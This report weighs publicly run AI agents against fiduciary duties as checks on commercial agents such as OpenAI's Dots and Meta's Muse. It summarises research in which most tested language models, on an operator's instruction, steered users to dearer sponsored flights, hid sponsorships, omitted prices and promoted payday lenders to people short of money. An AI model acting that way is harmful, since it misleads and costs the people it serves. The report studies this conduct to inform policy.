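# Publicly operated AI advisors as a check on commercial AI agents with conflicts of interest

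## How commercial AI agents are paid, and what a public one would be

An AI agent is software that advises a person and can act for them, for example by comparing products, filling in forms, booking travel or paying a bill. The agents now on sale run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to hold a conversation and, more recently, to operate a web browser. A commercial agent is one that a company runs for profit. A public agent would do the same work, but a public body or nonprofit would run or fund it, and it would earn nothing from what it recommends.

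The case for public agents starts from how commercial ones may earn their money. Someone who asks for a flight, a loan or a phone contract usually knows less than the agent about what is on offer, and if the agent also does the searching, that person sees only the options it presents. If the company behind the agent earns more from some options than from others, it has a conflict of interest, because it can gain from giving worse advice. Steering means acting on that conflict by moving the user towards an option that is worse for them because it earns the company more. A company can have a conflict of interest without steering, just as a doctor whose clinic owns a scanner may still order only the scans that patients need.

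### Dots and Muse in late 2026

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. They work inside its chatbot, ChatGPT, and can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, within the accounts the user has connected. At first, OpenAI offered them only to subscribers on its $100-a-month Pro plan. On 2 December it opened them to the $20 Plus plan and to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

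Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released its agent, Muse, three weeks before Dots appeared. Meta's launch statement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes an agent that fills out forms, negotiates for the user and keeps working after the user closes the app. Muse pays through a Stripe wallet and requests the user's approval before it sends an email or buys anything. A separate program, the Sentinel, checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet, and the user can read a log of everything Muse has done. Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) reports that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by 21 October. A quarter of them use it daily. Shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase exceeds $200.

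The request for approval protects users from purchases they do not want, but it does much less when they accept a purchase because the agent never showed them a better one.

### Four sources of income

With a subscription, the user pays a flat fee and the company earns the same whichever airline the user flies with. The company still has an incentive to cut costs, since it makes more from subscribers who cost less to serve. Forlini reports that OpenAI now sends some of the tasks people give to Dots to models that use less computing power than its best one. This might make the work worse, but it gives the company no reason to prefer one seller to another. Of the four sources of income, subscriptions create the least conflict over what to recommend.

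Advertising adds a second payer, and the conflict of interest is more serious if advertisers can pay to influence the advice. In principle, an advertisement beside an answer doesn't change the answer, whereas a paid mention inside it steers the user almost by design. Even if the company keeps advertising strictly separate from the advice, it earns more when conversations drift towards things that advertisers sell, and outsiders can't easily observe this weaker incentive.

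With commission, the seller pays when the agent completes a sale, so the operator's income depends on what the agent recommends. Osmonbekov reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts in October that Meta plans to charge businesses such a fee when Muse helps them make a sale, while most consumers will use the agent for free. A hypothetical 5 percent fee would earn Meta $10 on a $200 purchase, $15 on a $300 purchase, and nothing if the user decided not to buy. A uniform rate would remove the motive to favour one paying seller over another at the same price, but Meta would still have a motive to favour more expensive goods, sellers who pay over sellers who don't, and buying over not buying.

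Meta says that Muse carries no advertising and that it keeps people's conversations with Muse away from its advertising systems. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, points out that the second promise is so far only a policy, because an encrypted version that Meta itself could not read is not yet available. Even if Meta keeps both promises, the conflict from commission would remain, since Meta can collect a fee on completed sales without showing advertisements or sharing conversations.

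Companies can also favour their own products. Amazon runs a shopping assistant, Rufus, in its own shop, and the travel sites Expedia and Booking.com have assistants for choosing among the trips they sell. When such an assistant favours its company's own products, no outside sponsor is paying for the recommendation, so a rule that only requires companies to disclose sponsorship would not cover it.

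Most companies will mix these sources of revenue, and they have reason to look for more because personal agents are expensive to run. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to a report that Forlini cites, and Meta spent more cash than it took in during the third quarter. Zuckerberg said that Meta already earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its apps and expects Muse to bring in more than that. This suggests that how a company charges now is a poor guide to how it will charge in three years, though it isn't evidence of steering.

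### What OpenAI has promised about advertising

OpenAI published principles for advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026 and began showing ads in the United States the following month. It repeats the principles in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the page that announced the trial, and argues that ads widen access to AI by paying for the free tier and the cheap Go tier. People who dislike ads can upgrade to Plus or Pro, or stay on the free tier without ads and accept fewer messages a day. The principle most relevant to steering is "answer independence", which OpenAI states without qualification: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you."

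In October 2026 the company explained how it tries to keep that promise. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), a language model reads several turns of the conversation to infer what the user might want to buy, and advertisers then compete in an auction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the ad system as separate from the one that writes the reply, so that a fault in the advertising service does not delay the answer. On this account, information flows from the conversation to the ad but not back. This is a safeguard against the crudest kind of steering, in which a sponsor's name is slipped into the advice. However, the description comes from OpenAI itself, and users cannot confirm it from the answers they read.

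OpenAI's advertising business has grown fast. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads had reached 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of countries at 83, and the number of advertisers in late August at only 20,000.

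ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, so a billion dollars a year in ad revenue is less than a dollar per user, compared with $240 from a Plus subscriber. That average is crude because many of those users saw no ads, but it shows how much room OpenAI has to increase ad revenue. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced an ad format with product pictures, and new partnerships for attribution, the practice of tracing a sale back to the ad that prompted it. Better attribution makes advertising more like commission, because advertisers can tie what they spend to what people buy.

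OpenAI's ads and agents have so far reached different customers. Dots come with Plus and Pro, the plans OpenAI offers to people who want to avoid ads. Its agent steering users towards advertisers is therefore a future possibility. The conflict is nearer with Muse because Meta has already announced the fee.

### What models do when a company tells them to favour a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington, is the fullest test of how language models handle such conflicts. It sets out seven situations in which the user's interest and the company's diverge, based on a linguistic theory of cooperative conversation (be truthful, be relevant, say as much as the listener needs) and on American consumer-protection law. The researchers tested models from seven families, with 23 models in the main test.

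Most of the situations involve a flight from New York to Mumbai. The system prompt, a company's standing instructions to a model, gave the model the role of travel assistant on a booking website, with an instruction to "prioritize displaying flights" from three sponsoring airlines. The model then received a customer's request and two flights, a sponsored one costing between 1,200 and 1,500 and another costing between 500 and 699. Wu and colleagues describe the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but at the midpoints of those ranges it costs two and a quarter times as much. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of customer and reasoning setting (whether the model worked through the problem in writing before it answered). They drew the sponsoring airlines at random each time so that any preference a model had for a particular brand would average out.

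| Situation | What the researchers counted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants a recommendation | Recommending the dearer, sponsored flight | Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, Qwen 3 Next 70%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37%, Claude 4.5 Opus 28% |
| The user asks to book a particular unsponsored airline | Bringing up a sponsored flight anyway | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 88% |
| The reply describes both flights | Describing the sponsored one more favourably | Grok 4.1 Fast 96%, Qwen 3 Next 66%, Claude 4.5 Opus close to 0% |
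| The reply mentions a sponsored flight | Hiding the sponsorship | Average 65%; Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, GPT-5.1 89% |
| The sponsored flight compares badly on price | Leaving out prices | Average 21%; GPT-3.5 92%, Qwen 3 Next 24% |
| The user needs help with a maths problem | Promoting a paid study service as well as solving it | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, Gemini 3 Pro 39%, Claude 4.5 Opus 25%, GPT-5.1 0% |
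| The user is short of money | Suggesting a sponsoring payday lender | Above 60% in every model tested except Claude 4.5 Opus, at 0 to 1% |

In the first situation, 18 of the 23 models chose the sponsored flight more than half the time. GPT-5.1 interrupted a booking in 88 percent of cases on average across all conditions; the 94 percent in the paper's abstract comes from one condition. Wu and colleagues found no false statement about price, duration or stopovers in any reply, but the models did leave information out. A model that did well on one measure could still do badly on another. Claude 4.5 Opus almost always refused to promote payday lenders, yet when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it nearly always did not disclose the sponsorship.

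Richer customers fared worse. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1 percent of the time to customers with prestigious jobs, such as a neurosurgeon or a law firm's senior attorney, and 48.6 percent of the time to customers such as a warehouse worker or a single parent. Reasoning widened the gap, mostly by raising the rate for the privileged group. However, the prompts also gave the two groups different reasons to travel. The privileged customers were going to a concert or on holiday, while the others had to arrange a sick relative's care or deal with a landlord problem. The gap could therefore also arise if the models recommended the sponsored flight less often to people in an emergency.

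A follow-up experiment deals with part of this problem by stating the customer's wealth outright, from $400 to $200,000, along with the commission the website would earn, at 1, 10 or 20 percent of the fare. Wu and colleagues then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

P(sponsored) = σ( α + β · (c_n − c_s) / w + γ · r · c_s )

Here c_s and c_n are the fares of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the customer's wealth and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α is the model's underlying leaning towards the sponsor. Because the sponsored flight costs more, the fraction after β is negative, and it grows in size as the customer gets poorer, so a high β makes a model less likely to choose the sponsored flight for poorer customers. A high γ would mean that the model favours the sponsored flight more when the company stands to earn more.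 Most models showed a strong underlying leaning and took some account of the customer's wealth, but their response to the commission was weak and inconsistent. Some already chose the sponsor so often that a higher commission had little room to show an effect. Even so, the models seemed to be following the company's instructions more than pursuing a higher commission.

Wu and colleagues wrote the bias into the prompt and measured how far each model went along with it. They stress that the prompt only suggested the bias and left the models free to decline, and the wide spread between models shows that some did. The results measure how readily models obey the operator, the company that deploys them. They do not show how ChatGPT behaves with advertising, since OpenAI says it gives no sponsor's instructions to the model that writes the answer. They also predate Dots and Muse, and the models tested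 are old; OpenAI's agents now run on the GPT-6 series. The results apply most directly to a travel site or shop that rents a model and writes its own instructions. Such a company could try to steer users by adding one sentence to its prompt, and most of the models tested would comply more often than not.

A one-sentence instruction can also reduce sponsored recommendations, though not reliably. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's best interests, most recommended the sponsor less often, but for many the rate stayed well above zero. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended the sponsored flight more often, frequently more than 90 percent of the time. This instruction came from the operator. For those who would leave the problem to competition, it also matters whether users can remove sponsored recommendations with their own prompts.

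### Whether users notice

Steering would matter less if people could spot it and go elsewhere. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Talk Back*, tested this with 179 participants and a chatbot that inserted personalised product advertisements into its answers. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements and preferred answers that contained hidden ones. When the chatbot disclosed its advertising, participants tended not to click on the notice and instead tried to change their advertising settings by asking the chatbot.

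This was a research chatbot with a modest number of participants, and it blended ads into its answers, which OpenAI says it does not do. Still, the finding weakens a common argument that advertising does no harm. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its trial had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users seldom dismissed the ads. That is mildly reassuring for ads that are separate from the answer. But if people like steered answers as much as honest ones, or more, a company could steer its users for years without any change in its trust metrics. Detecting steering requires comparing the advice with the other options the user had.

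### What would count as a public agent

A public agent could take at least three forms, which differ mainly in who can give it orders and who can cut its funding. If a ministry ran it as a government service, elected politicians would answer for its mistakes but could also tell it what to recommend. If an independent public body ran it, with its own board and a mandate in law like many central banks and public broadcasters, ministers could change its course only slowly and in the open. A nonprofit would operate outside the state on grants, donations or members' fees, so it would be free of ministers' control but dependent on its funders. A nonprofit agent that took commissions from sellers would not count as public here, regardless of its charter. An agent that takes no commissions may still have other conflicts of interest, for instance if it is run by a ministry that would rather people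 did not claim every benefit they are owed.

Most proposals treat such an agent as a public option, a publicly provided service that people can choose alongside private ones, as public libraries exist alongside bookshops. Its reach would depend on take-up, the share of eligible people who use it. Take-up depends heavily on the default, which is what people get if they make no choice, such as the agent preinstalled on a new phone.

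A public agent might also matter to people who never use it, by serving as a yardstick, a comparable provider against which they can judge the prices and conduct of others. If the public agent finds a flight for 600 and a commercial one keeps proposing flights at 1,300, people can ask why. But commercial agents may have captive users, who won't switch because of inattention, habit or cost. The market could then segment, with price-sensitive customers leaving for the public agent and companies charging or steering the remaining ones more than before.

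The main legal alternative to a public agent is a fiduciary duty, which requires acting in the client's interest and avoiding or managing conflicts of interest. Lawyers and trustees owe this duty to the people they serve, and a legislature could impose it on the companies that run agents. Others would adopt neither measure and expect companies to compete for users by offering agents that people can trust. Advocates of all three approaches can accept that commissions and paid placement create a conflict of interest. They disagree about what would keep a company from acting on that conflict when its users cannot easily tell: competition from a public agent that gains nothing from steering users, punishment by a court, or the fear of losing customers to another company.

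## The case for a public or nonprofit agent

Most people who want governments to build AI are thinking of models and computing power, not agents that do tasks such as booking flights. But much of the case for a public agent still comes from their arguments, which draw on an older theory of public services.

### The public-option argument

The law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott set out that theory in their book *The Public Option* (2019). They define a public option as a service that guarantees everyone access at a controlled price and exists alongside private services. It reaches people who would otherwise go without and gives private companies a competitor that does not have to make a profit. The Roosevelt Institute (2026), a progressive think tank, uses the term more loosely, for various ways a government takes a direct part in providing a good or service. The narrower definition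 is more useful here because it requires private services to exist alongside the public one, and a public agent can act as a check on commercial agents only if they still operate.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, applied the idea to AI in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (2023). They predicted that using AI in the late 2020s would be like having a butler who joins every conversation, never forgets and is "surreptitiously working to further the interests of one of these for-profit corporations". They doubt that competition will solve the problem, because few companies can afford to build a model when, by their estimate, the computing for a single training run costs more than $100 million. Start-ups add little choice, since they rely on the large companies' models and cloud services and often sell themselves to those companies. A government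 can afford the cost, so Schneier and Sanders want Congress to fund models that federal experts develop under political oversight and that small businesses and nonprofits can build on.

Schneier and Sanders reject licensing a company's model or relying on nonprofits, though both would be cheaper than building a public model. If the federal government licensed a model, it would not know in detail how the company had trained it and could not control its inner workings. Nonprofits already build models, but their donors and leaders change, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Schneier and Sanders admit that a public model might be worse than private ones and improve more slowly, but they think wider access would justify these drawbacks.

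Schneier's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024) adds that a public option would discipline private companies because it would "set an implicit standard that private services must surpass to compete", covering price, quality and the ethics of how companies develop their models. He compares it to a public option in health care, a government insurance plan. In the left-wing magazine Jacobin, *Enough With the "Public Option" Already* (2026) objects that the latest health-care proposals would force public plans to mimic private insurers. Similarly, if a legislature made a public agent cover its costs from sellers' commissions so that it did not undercut private companies, the agent would have the same conflict of interest as they do.

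Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, see government dependence on private companies as the main danger. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), they cite Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine as an example of how one person can undercut government policy. They argue that public AI would add competition even if the government kept it for its own use, because agencies could do work in-house when contractors' offers were poor. But that would put pressure only on companies that sell to the government, and a household that wants to leave its commercial agent needs an alternative it can use itself.

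Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that public provision is still needed when models are free to download. After a model is released, somebody still has to adapt it to particular tasks, keep it available and pay for the computers that run it. Companies can also withdraw free access, as Alibaba did in April 2026 with its coding tool, Qwen Code. Tan and colleagues therefore want public money to pay for running models as well as training them. This matters a great deal for an agent, which uses computing power for every request.

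The closest proposal to a public agent comes from the journalist Ezra Klein's New York Times column of 31 May 2026, *We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands* (reprinted in the San Juan Daily Star as *There's something else we should be worrying about*). Klein suggests that at least one model as capable as the best private ones should perhaps be under direct public control. He also imagines a system that helps people do their taxes using the tax authority's data on their income, and a "digital concierge" that finds government services that might help them. Companies have little reason to build the concierge, since nobody pays a commission when a family claims a benefit. Sitaraman and Pascal likewise argue that the industry has put far less effort into veterans' benefits than into advertising because "that's not where the money is".

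### Three ways to discipline commercial agents

Schneier's "implicit standard" could work in several ways. Users could leave commercial agents for the public one. The public agent could show what advice looks like without a conflict of interest. Or regulators and large buyers could demand its practices from other providers.

Losing users deters a company from steering only if enough of them leave. Suppose a company earns $100 a year from each user when it advises honestly and $120 when it steers. Steering pays unless more than one user in six leaves because of it. In general, if honest advice earns m per user and steering adds s, the break-even share of users leaving is s / (m + s). A company that earned only $20 per user from honest advice and another $20 from steering would have to lose half its users before steering stopped paying. The companies that depend most on steering are therefore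 the hardest to deter this way.

Only users who leave because of the steering count in this sum. People who would switch to the public agent anyway, perhaps because it is free, give the company no reason to behave better. Users who cannot tell that an agent is steering them won't leave over it, and participants in the experiment by Tang, Sun and colleagues struggled to notice even advertisements inside the answers. The public agent's quality also matters, because few people will leave a good commercial agent for a mediocre public one, and companies can beat a low standard without changing anything. Schneier and Sanders, however, would accept a worse public model for the sake of access.

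A public agent can serve as a point of comparison even if it has few users. A newspaper or a consumer group could put the same requests to a public agent and a commercial one and publish the differences, much as American reformers hoped to judge private electricity prices against those of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The comparison is informative only if both agents have the same offers and the same information about the user, and if the public agent is competent enough to be a benchmark. Otherwise, a commercial agent that recommends a more expensive flight might be steering the user or might have information that the user hates stopovers, and a public agent that recommends a cheaper flight might have left out the baggage fee.

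Sellers may not let a public agent see their offers. *Consumer Agents* (2026), in the Washington University Law Review, describes how businesses have long used lawsuits and technical barriers against tools that help people shop, and reports that Amazon and others are now doing so successfully against consumers who shop with ChatGPT and other agents. The article also argues for outside help on historical grounds, because New Deal laws strengthened labour unions for workers and stockbrokers for investors but created nothing similar for consumers.

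A public agent could influence the market even if it has few users and no one closely compares its advice with that of other agents, as long as regulators or buyers adopt its practices as a norm. If it kept a record of every option it considered, including those it did not show the user, companies would find it harder to tell a regulator that such records were impractical. Tan and colleagues suggest that governments make access for auditors a condition of public funding and that public bodies keep old versions of their models, so that outsiders can check which version they are testing. Sitaraman and Pascal expect officials who build AI to become better judges of the AI that companies sell.

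However, somebody with authority has to act on the example. A regulator could write the practice into a rule, or a government department could refuse to buy agents that lack it. If neither does, companies can carry on as before. Tan and colleagues answer critics who would rather regulate companies than build public AI by arguing that it complements regulation by demonstrating good practice. A public agent used this way would support a fiduciary duty on commercial agents more than compete with it.

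### What governments have built so far

*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a Vanderbilt University comparison, sorts government programmes into four approaches. Countries often mix them, as the United Arab Emirates does.

| Approach | What the government does | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Obtains AI from private companies | The US National AI Research Resource pilot, which relies mainly on donated computing power and model access; IndiaAI, which gets more than 18,000 AI chips from ten companies | Dependence on the companies, and a stronger position for those that already dominate |
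| Networked collaboration | Funds universities, research institutes and nonprofits that work together | New York's Empire AI; Canada's AI research institutes | Difficulty matching private companies' scale without long-term funding |
| State-corporate fusion | Directs the industry through investment funds and state-owned companies | China; the United Arab Emirates | Difficulty telling public benefit from private gain |
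| Public options | Builds and runs AI itself, alongside private companies | Japan's ABCI computing service; the Emirates' Falcon model; the US research model AuroraGPT | The need for steady spending and skilled public staff |

A government could use any of these approaches for a consumer agent, but they would not protect users equally well. Outsourcing would be quickest, but the company running the agent might also sell advertising or take commissions elsewhere, and the contract would have to prevent that business from influencing the advice. A university network could develop and test an agent, but it would be poorly suited to handling millions of people's bookings and complaints. State-corporate fusion would give the state a conflict of interest, because it would own shares in companies that profit from sales. The public option fits best, though it would also require the most from the government.

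Sitaraman and Parek divide the AI industry into four layers: hardware, cloud computing, data and models, and the applications that people use. Most of the public programmes they describe pay for computing power, data or models. Falcon serves Arabic speakers and AuroraGPT serves researchers, but neither helps a consumer choose a phone contract. Nor does Apertus, a Swiss public model that Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) calls the best example of AI development in the public interest.

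The label "public AI" can hide this gap. Aspen Digital quotes Joshua Tan's definition, which covers systems that are "publicly accessible, publicly funded, publicly provisioned, or governed by a public body". Any one of these conditions is enough, so the definition includes a supercomputer for university researchers and, read literally, the free tier of ChatGPT.

### The nonprofit version

The project that works most directly on disloyal agents is Loyal Agents, which Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit best known for testing products, runs with Stanford University. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* names the central risk as agents "optimized for vendors, platforms, or hidden incentives" rather than for the people they represent. Consumer Reports' *Loyal Agents* lists three questions for the project: how an agent can make transactions securely for a consumer, what legal duties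 it should owe its user, and how to keep it in line with the user's preferences.

One part of the project is a neutral rating service, which would test agents in closed environments and use a language model to judge how loyally they behaved. Another is the Human Context Protocol, a technical standard for connecting chatbots to separate software that manages what they remember about a user. If it lets people take their preferences with them, they will find it easier to leave a commercial agent. The project is also working on a way for users to authorise an agent to act for them and later revoke that permission.

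Consumer Reports already has some experience acting for consumers through Permission Slip, a service that sends companies requests about people's personal data. Its *Engineering "Loyalty By Design" In Agentic Systems* suggests that loyalty might set nonprofit agents apart, and describes a travel or shopping agent that would resist hidden kickbacks. In mid-2026, though, Stanford still described Loyal Agents as applied research and prototyping. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) puts the project's evaluation framework at version 0.7 in April. It starts from the problem that commercial AI providers generally do not agree in their consumer terms to act as fiduciaries. Anyone testing an agent's loyalty therefore has to define loyalty before holding a company to it.

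For now, Consumer Reports is mostly trying to create norms. According to *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents*, it and the GliaNet Alliance have discussed how to build market pressure for loyal agents. The alliance has a pledge for companies willing to act as fiduciaries. Consumer Reports has also published a standard for AI in financial products, and its announcement includes the question a customer would want answered: "Is it working for you, or for the company?" Neither the pledge nor the standard binds a company that ignores it.

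Advocates of a public agent need to explain why one is needed if a rating service can show that a commercial agent steers its users. The best answer is probably that a bad rating does more damage when users have a better alternative. A rating service is much cheaper, however, and needs no users of its own, though it must be independent of the companies it rates. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*, which raises the concern that agents will become "sophisticated sales funnels", reports that Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa all sent people to the project's second workshop. Companies may adopt a standard more readily if they helped to write it, but they may also press for one that is easy to meet.

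### How much of the argument applies to biased advice

Apart from the passage about the butler, the main advocates of public AI say little about biased advice. Schneier and Sanders write mostly about power. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, endorse the senator's question about whether a handful of billionaires will determine humanity's future. By August they had gone further with *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). Klein worries that Goldman Sachs can afford computing power that public universities cannot. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, come closer to the problem of steering by objecting to agents controlled by the companies that already stand between users and products.

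Concentration and conflict of interest are separate problems. A hundred travel agents could compete fiercely and still steer customers toward the bookings that pay the most commission. A monopolist that charges a flat subscription could overcharge its customers without steering them. A public model might break up the concentration that worries Schneier and Sanders but leave steering much as it was.

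Their original proposal also does not require the government to control or fund applications such as those that build AI into consumer devices, even though steering happens in applications. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the bias came from an instruction that a travel site gave to the model, and a site could give a public model the same instruction.

Sitaraman and Pascal also want to revive structural separation, which fits the problem better, although it concerns rules for private companies. Structural separation is the old American practice of barring the owner of essential infrastructure from businesses that depend on it. Railways, for instance, could not own coal companies, because they would have favoured their own coal. Sitaraman and Pascal would separate chip makers, cloud providers and model developers from one another. Extending the principle to applications would stop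 a company that owns a shop from running the agent that tells people what to buy there.

The claim about incentives does apply to agents, because an agent with no shareholders to pay and no income from sellers has less reason to steer its users. To get this benefit, a public body has to run the agent itself and refuse sellers' money, but it does not have to train a model. This weakens one common objection. In reply to Klein, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The government has no business in AI* warns that a government model would be "obsolete before it was finished" and that the state would have to bid against the richest companies in history for engineers. An agent that ran on an existing model would avoid much of that cost.

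Schneier and Sanders's objection to licensing would then apply again. The public body could write the agent's instructions and turn down commissions, but it could not easily find out whether the model's developer had trained it to favour certain sellers. An open model with published training data, such as Apertus, would be easier to check, but it would also need to be good enough for the work.

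## The case for binding commercial agents with fiduciary duties

A legislature could also require commercial agents to put their users' interests first, with penalties larger than what companies earn by steering users. Nobody would then need a public agent as an alternative. The duty would protect even people who never compare agents and use whichever one came with their phone, whereas a public option mainly protects the people who choose it.

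### What a duty of loyalty would require

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, brought the idea of fiduciary duties into technology policy when he proposed treating companies such as Facebook and Google as "information fiduciaries". Doctors, lawyers and accountants owe their clients care, confidentiality and loyalty, and Balkin would impose similar duties on companies that collect personal data. Unlike most of those companies' services, an agent both recommends things and buys them, so it can act against a user's interests without misusing any data. *Fiduciary law to promote value alignment in AI systems* (Boine, 2023) therefore treats AI fiduciaries as a separate category.

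In *AI Loyalty by Design*, Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues (2021) treat "for whom does an AI system work?" as the basic question. They want developers to design some systems from the outset to benefit users first, and to disclose any conflicts they cannot avoid. The same four people give more detail in an earlier paper, *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020). They say developers should remove clear conflicts of interest, prominently disclose the rest to users, and let users or auditors see what goals the system pursues. They also suggest that a company's income should depend on people using its assistant and not on what the assistant does, which would allow a flat subscription but rule out a sales commission.

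The most detailed proposal for agents is a Stanford policy brief, *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026). It would place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy an agent, since software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. They would have four obligations:

- to disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could influence the agent's decisions;
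- to prevent the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests;
- to use the data an agent gathers only for the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- to obtain the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, for instance in financial services.

The second obligation is the most important. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure alone fails because users may never see the options an agent rejected. Consumer Reports states the same obligation more strongly in its standard for financial products, asking companies to make the consumer's financial interests the "primary optimization objective".

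Someone still has to work out what a user's best interests are. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out a six-step procedure. For a flight-booking agent, the designer first defines the context (booking travel) and then identifies the principal, the person to whom the agent owes loyalty (the traveller rather than the airline). The third step is to assess that person's interests from behaviour, stated preferences, measures of well-being or a legal standard of what a reasonable traveller would want. If there are several principals, such as two customers who want the last cheap seat, the fourth step is to choose a rule for weighing their interests that ignores the company's own profit. The fifth step is to check that the system serves these interests, and the sixth is to check that it meets the standard of care for its field.

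The third step is the hardest because behaviour is a poor guide to people's interests, and they often want a fiduciary precisely when they cannot judge those interests themselves. Benthall and Shekman note that trust law addresses a similar problem through the prudent investor rule, which ties a trustee's duty to modern portfolio theory instead of each beneficiary's tastes. They imagine a "prudent user rule" under which a court could find a social media company negligent for treating time spent on its service as evidence of benefit to users. No such rule exists for choosing a hotel. Aguirre and colleagues suggest a narrower approach, in which the law would distinguish poor recommendations that earn the company a kickback from those that fall short only because the user's wishes were unclear. Courts could deal with the first kind well before there was agreement on what perfect loyalty meant.

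Records, which trustees and investment advisers already have to keep, make either kind of case easier to judge. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, calls for audit trails that record the reasons for design decisions affecting users and that independent reviewers or regulators can use. For a shopping agent, a log of the options it found and the payments its operator stood to receive would be at least as useful, because one line in a prompt that no design document mentions may cause the agent to steer users.

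According to Lange, a conflict of interest can breach a fiduciary's duty even if nobody loses money. A trustee who puts a trust's funds into a venture she profits from has done wrong even if the venture succeeds. A fiduciary must eliminate the conflict if possible. If she cannot, she must neutralise it so that it does not affect her judgement, and if that is also impossible, she must give up the activity. Lange thinks neutralising is harder for AI than for financial advice, because companies may train assistants on the same measures of engagement that earn them money. This is a good argument about companionship apps, but it applies less to a sales commission, which a company can keep out of the model's training and instructions, or stop charging.

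These writers disagree about whether the duty already exists. Lange argues that a company can take it on by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites reliance, whatever the contract says. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would agree, and want Congress to legislate. Their proposal would also cover more of the cases relevant to this report, because it applies whenever an agent acts with a user's delegated authority, though they would start with finance and health care, where fiduciary duties are already familiar. Lange's framework is for assistants that people use over weeks or months, so it might not cover a travel site's assistant that a customer uses once, like the one in the experiments by Wu and colleagues.

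### Khan and Pozen's critique

The best-known attack on Balkin's proposal is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019). Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School argue that a company cannot be loyal to its users if its profits depend on exploiting them. Directors also owe duties to shareholders, so Khan and Pozen think a new duty to users would either undercut those duties or be weak. Doctors have some conflicts of interest with patients, but a company that depends on targeted advertising has a constant conflict with every user. Khan and Pozen also fear that the fiduciary label would cause "an enervating complacency" and lead governments to give up on stronger measures, such as breaking companies up.

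The legal part of this objection has a fairly good answer. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) replies to Khan and Pozen, and Benthall and Shekman briefly make the central point that directors must obey the law while they pursue profit, and that fines hurt shareholders too. A duty to users would be one more legal constraint, like a rule against pollution.

The economic part is harder to answer. A company that earns its money from steering users will read a vague duty as narrowly as it can. A strict duty amounts to a ban on that way of making money. Aguirre and colleagues accept this and say that loyal AI requires a different business model. That change is easier for personal agents than for social media, since OpenAI already sells its agents by subscription. A strict duty would still prevent Meta from taking its planned commission on sales through Muse.

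### What happened when financial advisers owed the duty

Financial advice is the best place to test the effects of fiduciary duties, because American advisers have long worked under two standards. Registered investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty. In most states, brokers, who usually earn commissions, for decades only had to recommend "suitable" products, which could still be expensive.

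Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained actors to advisers with different investment portfolios. Some portfolios reflected mistakes that advisers could profit from, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others were already sensible, with cheap index funds, which track the whole market and earn advisers little. The actors made more than 250 visits, all in the Boston area, according to Schoar's 2015 statement to a congressional forum, *Middle Class Economics Forum*. Advisers encouraged index funds in only 7.5 percent of sessions and pushed actively managed funds, which charge more, in half of them. They often reinforced a client's mistake when it helped them sell something.

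Schoar also reports that advisers with a fiduciary duty gave better and less biased advice than brokers. The actors played the same roles with both groups, so differences between clients can't explain the result. But more scrupulous people may have chosen to become fiduciaries, so the study doesn't show that the duty itself improved the advice.

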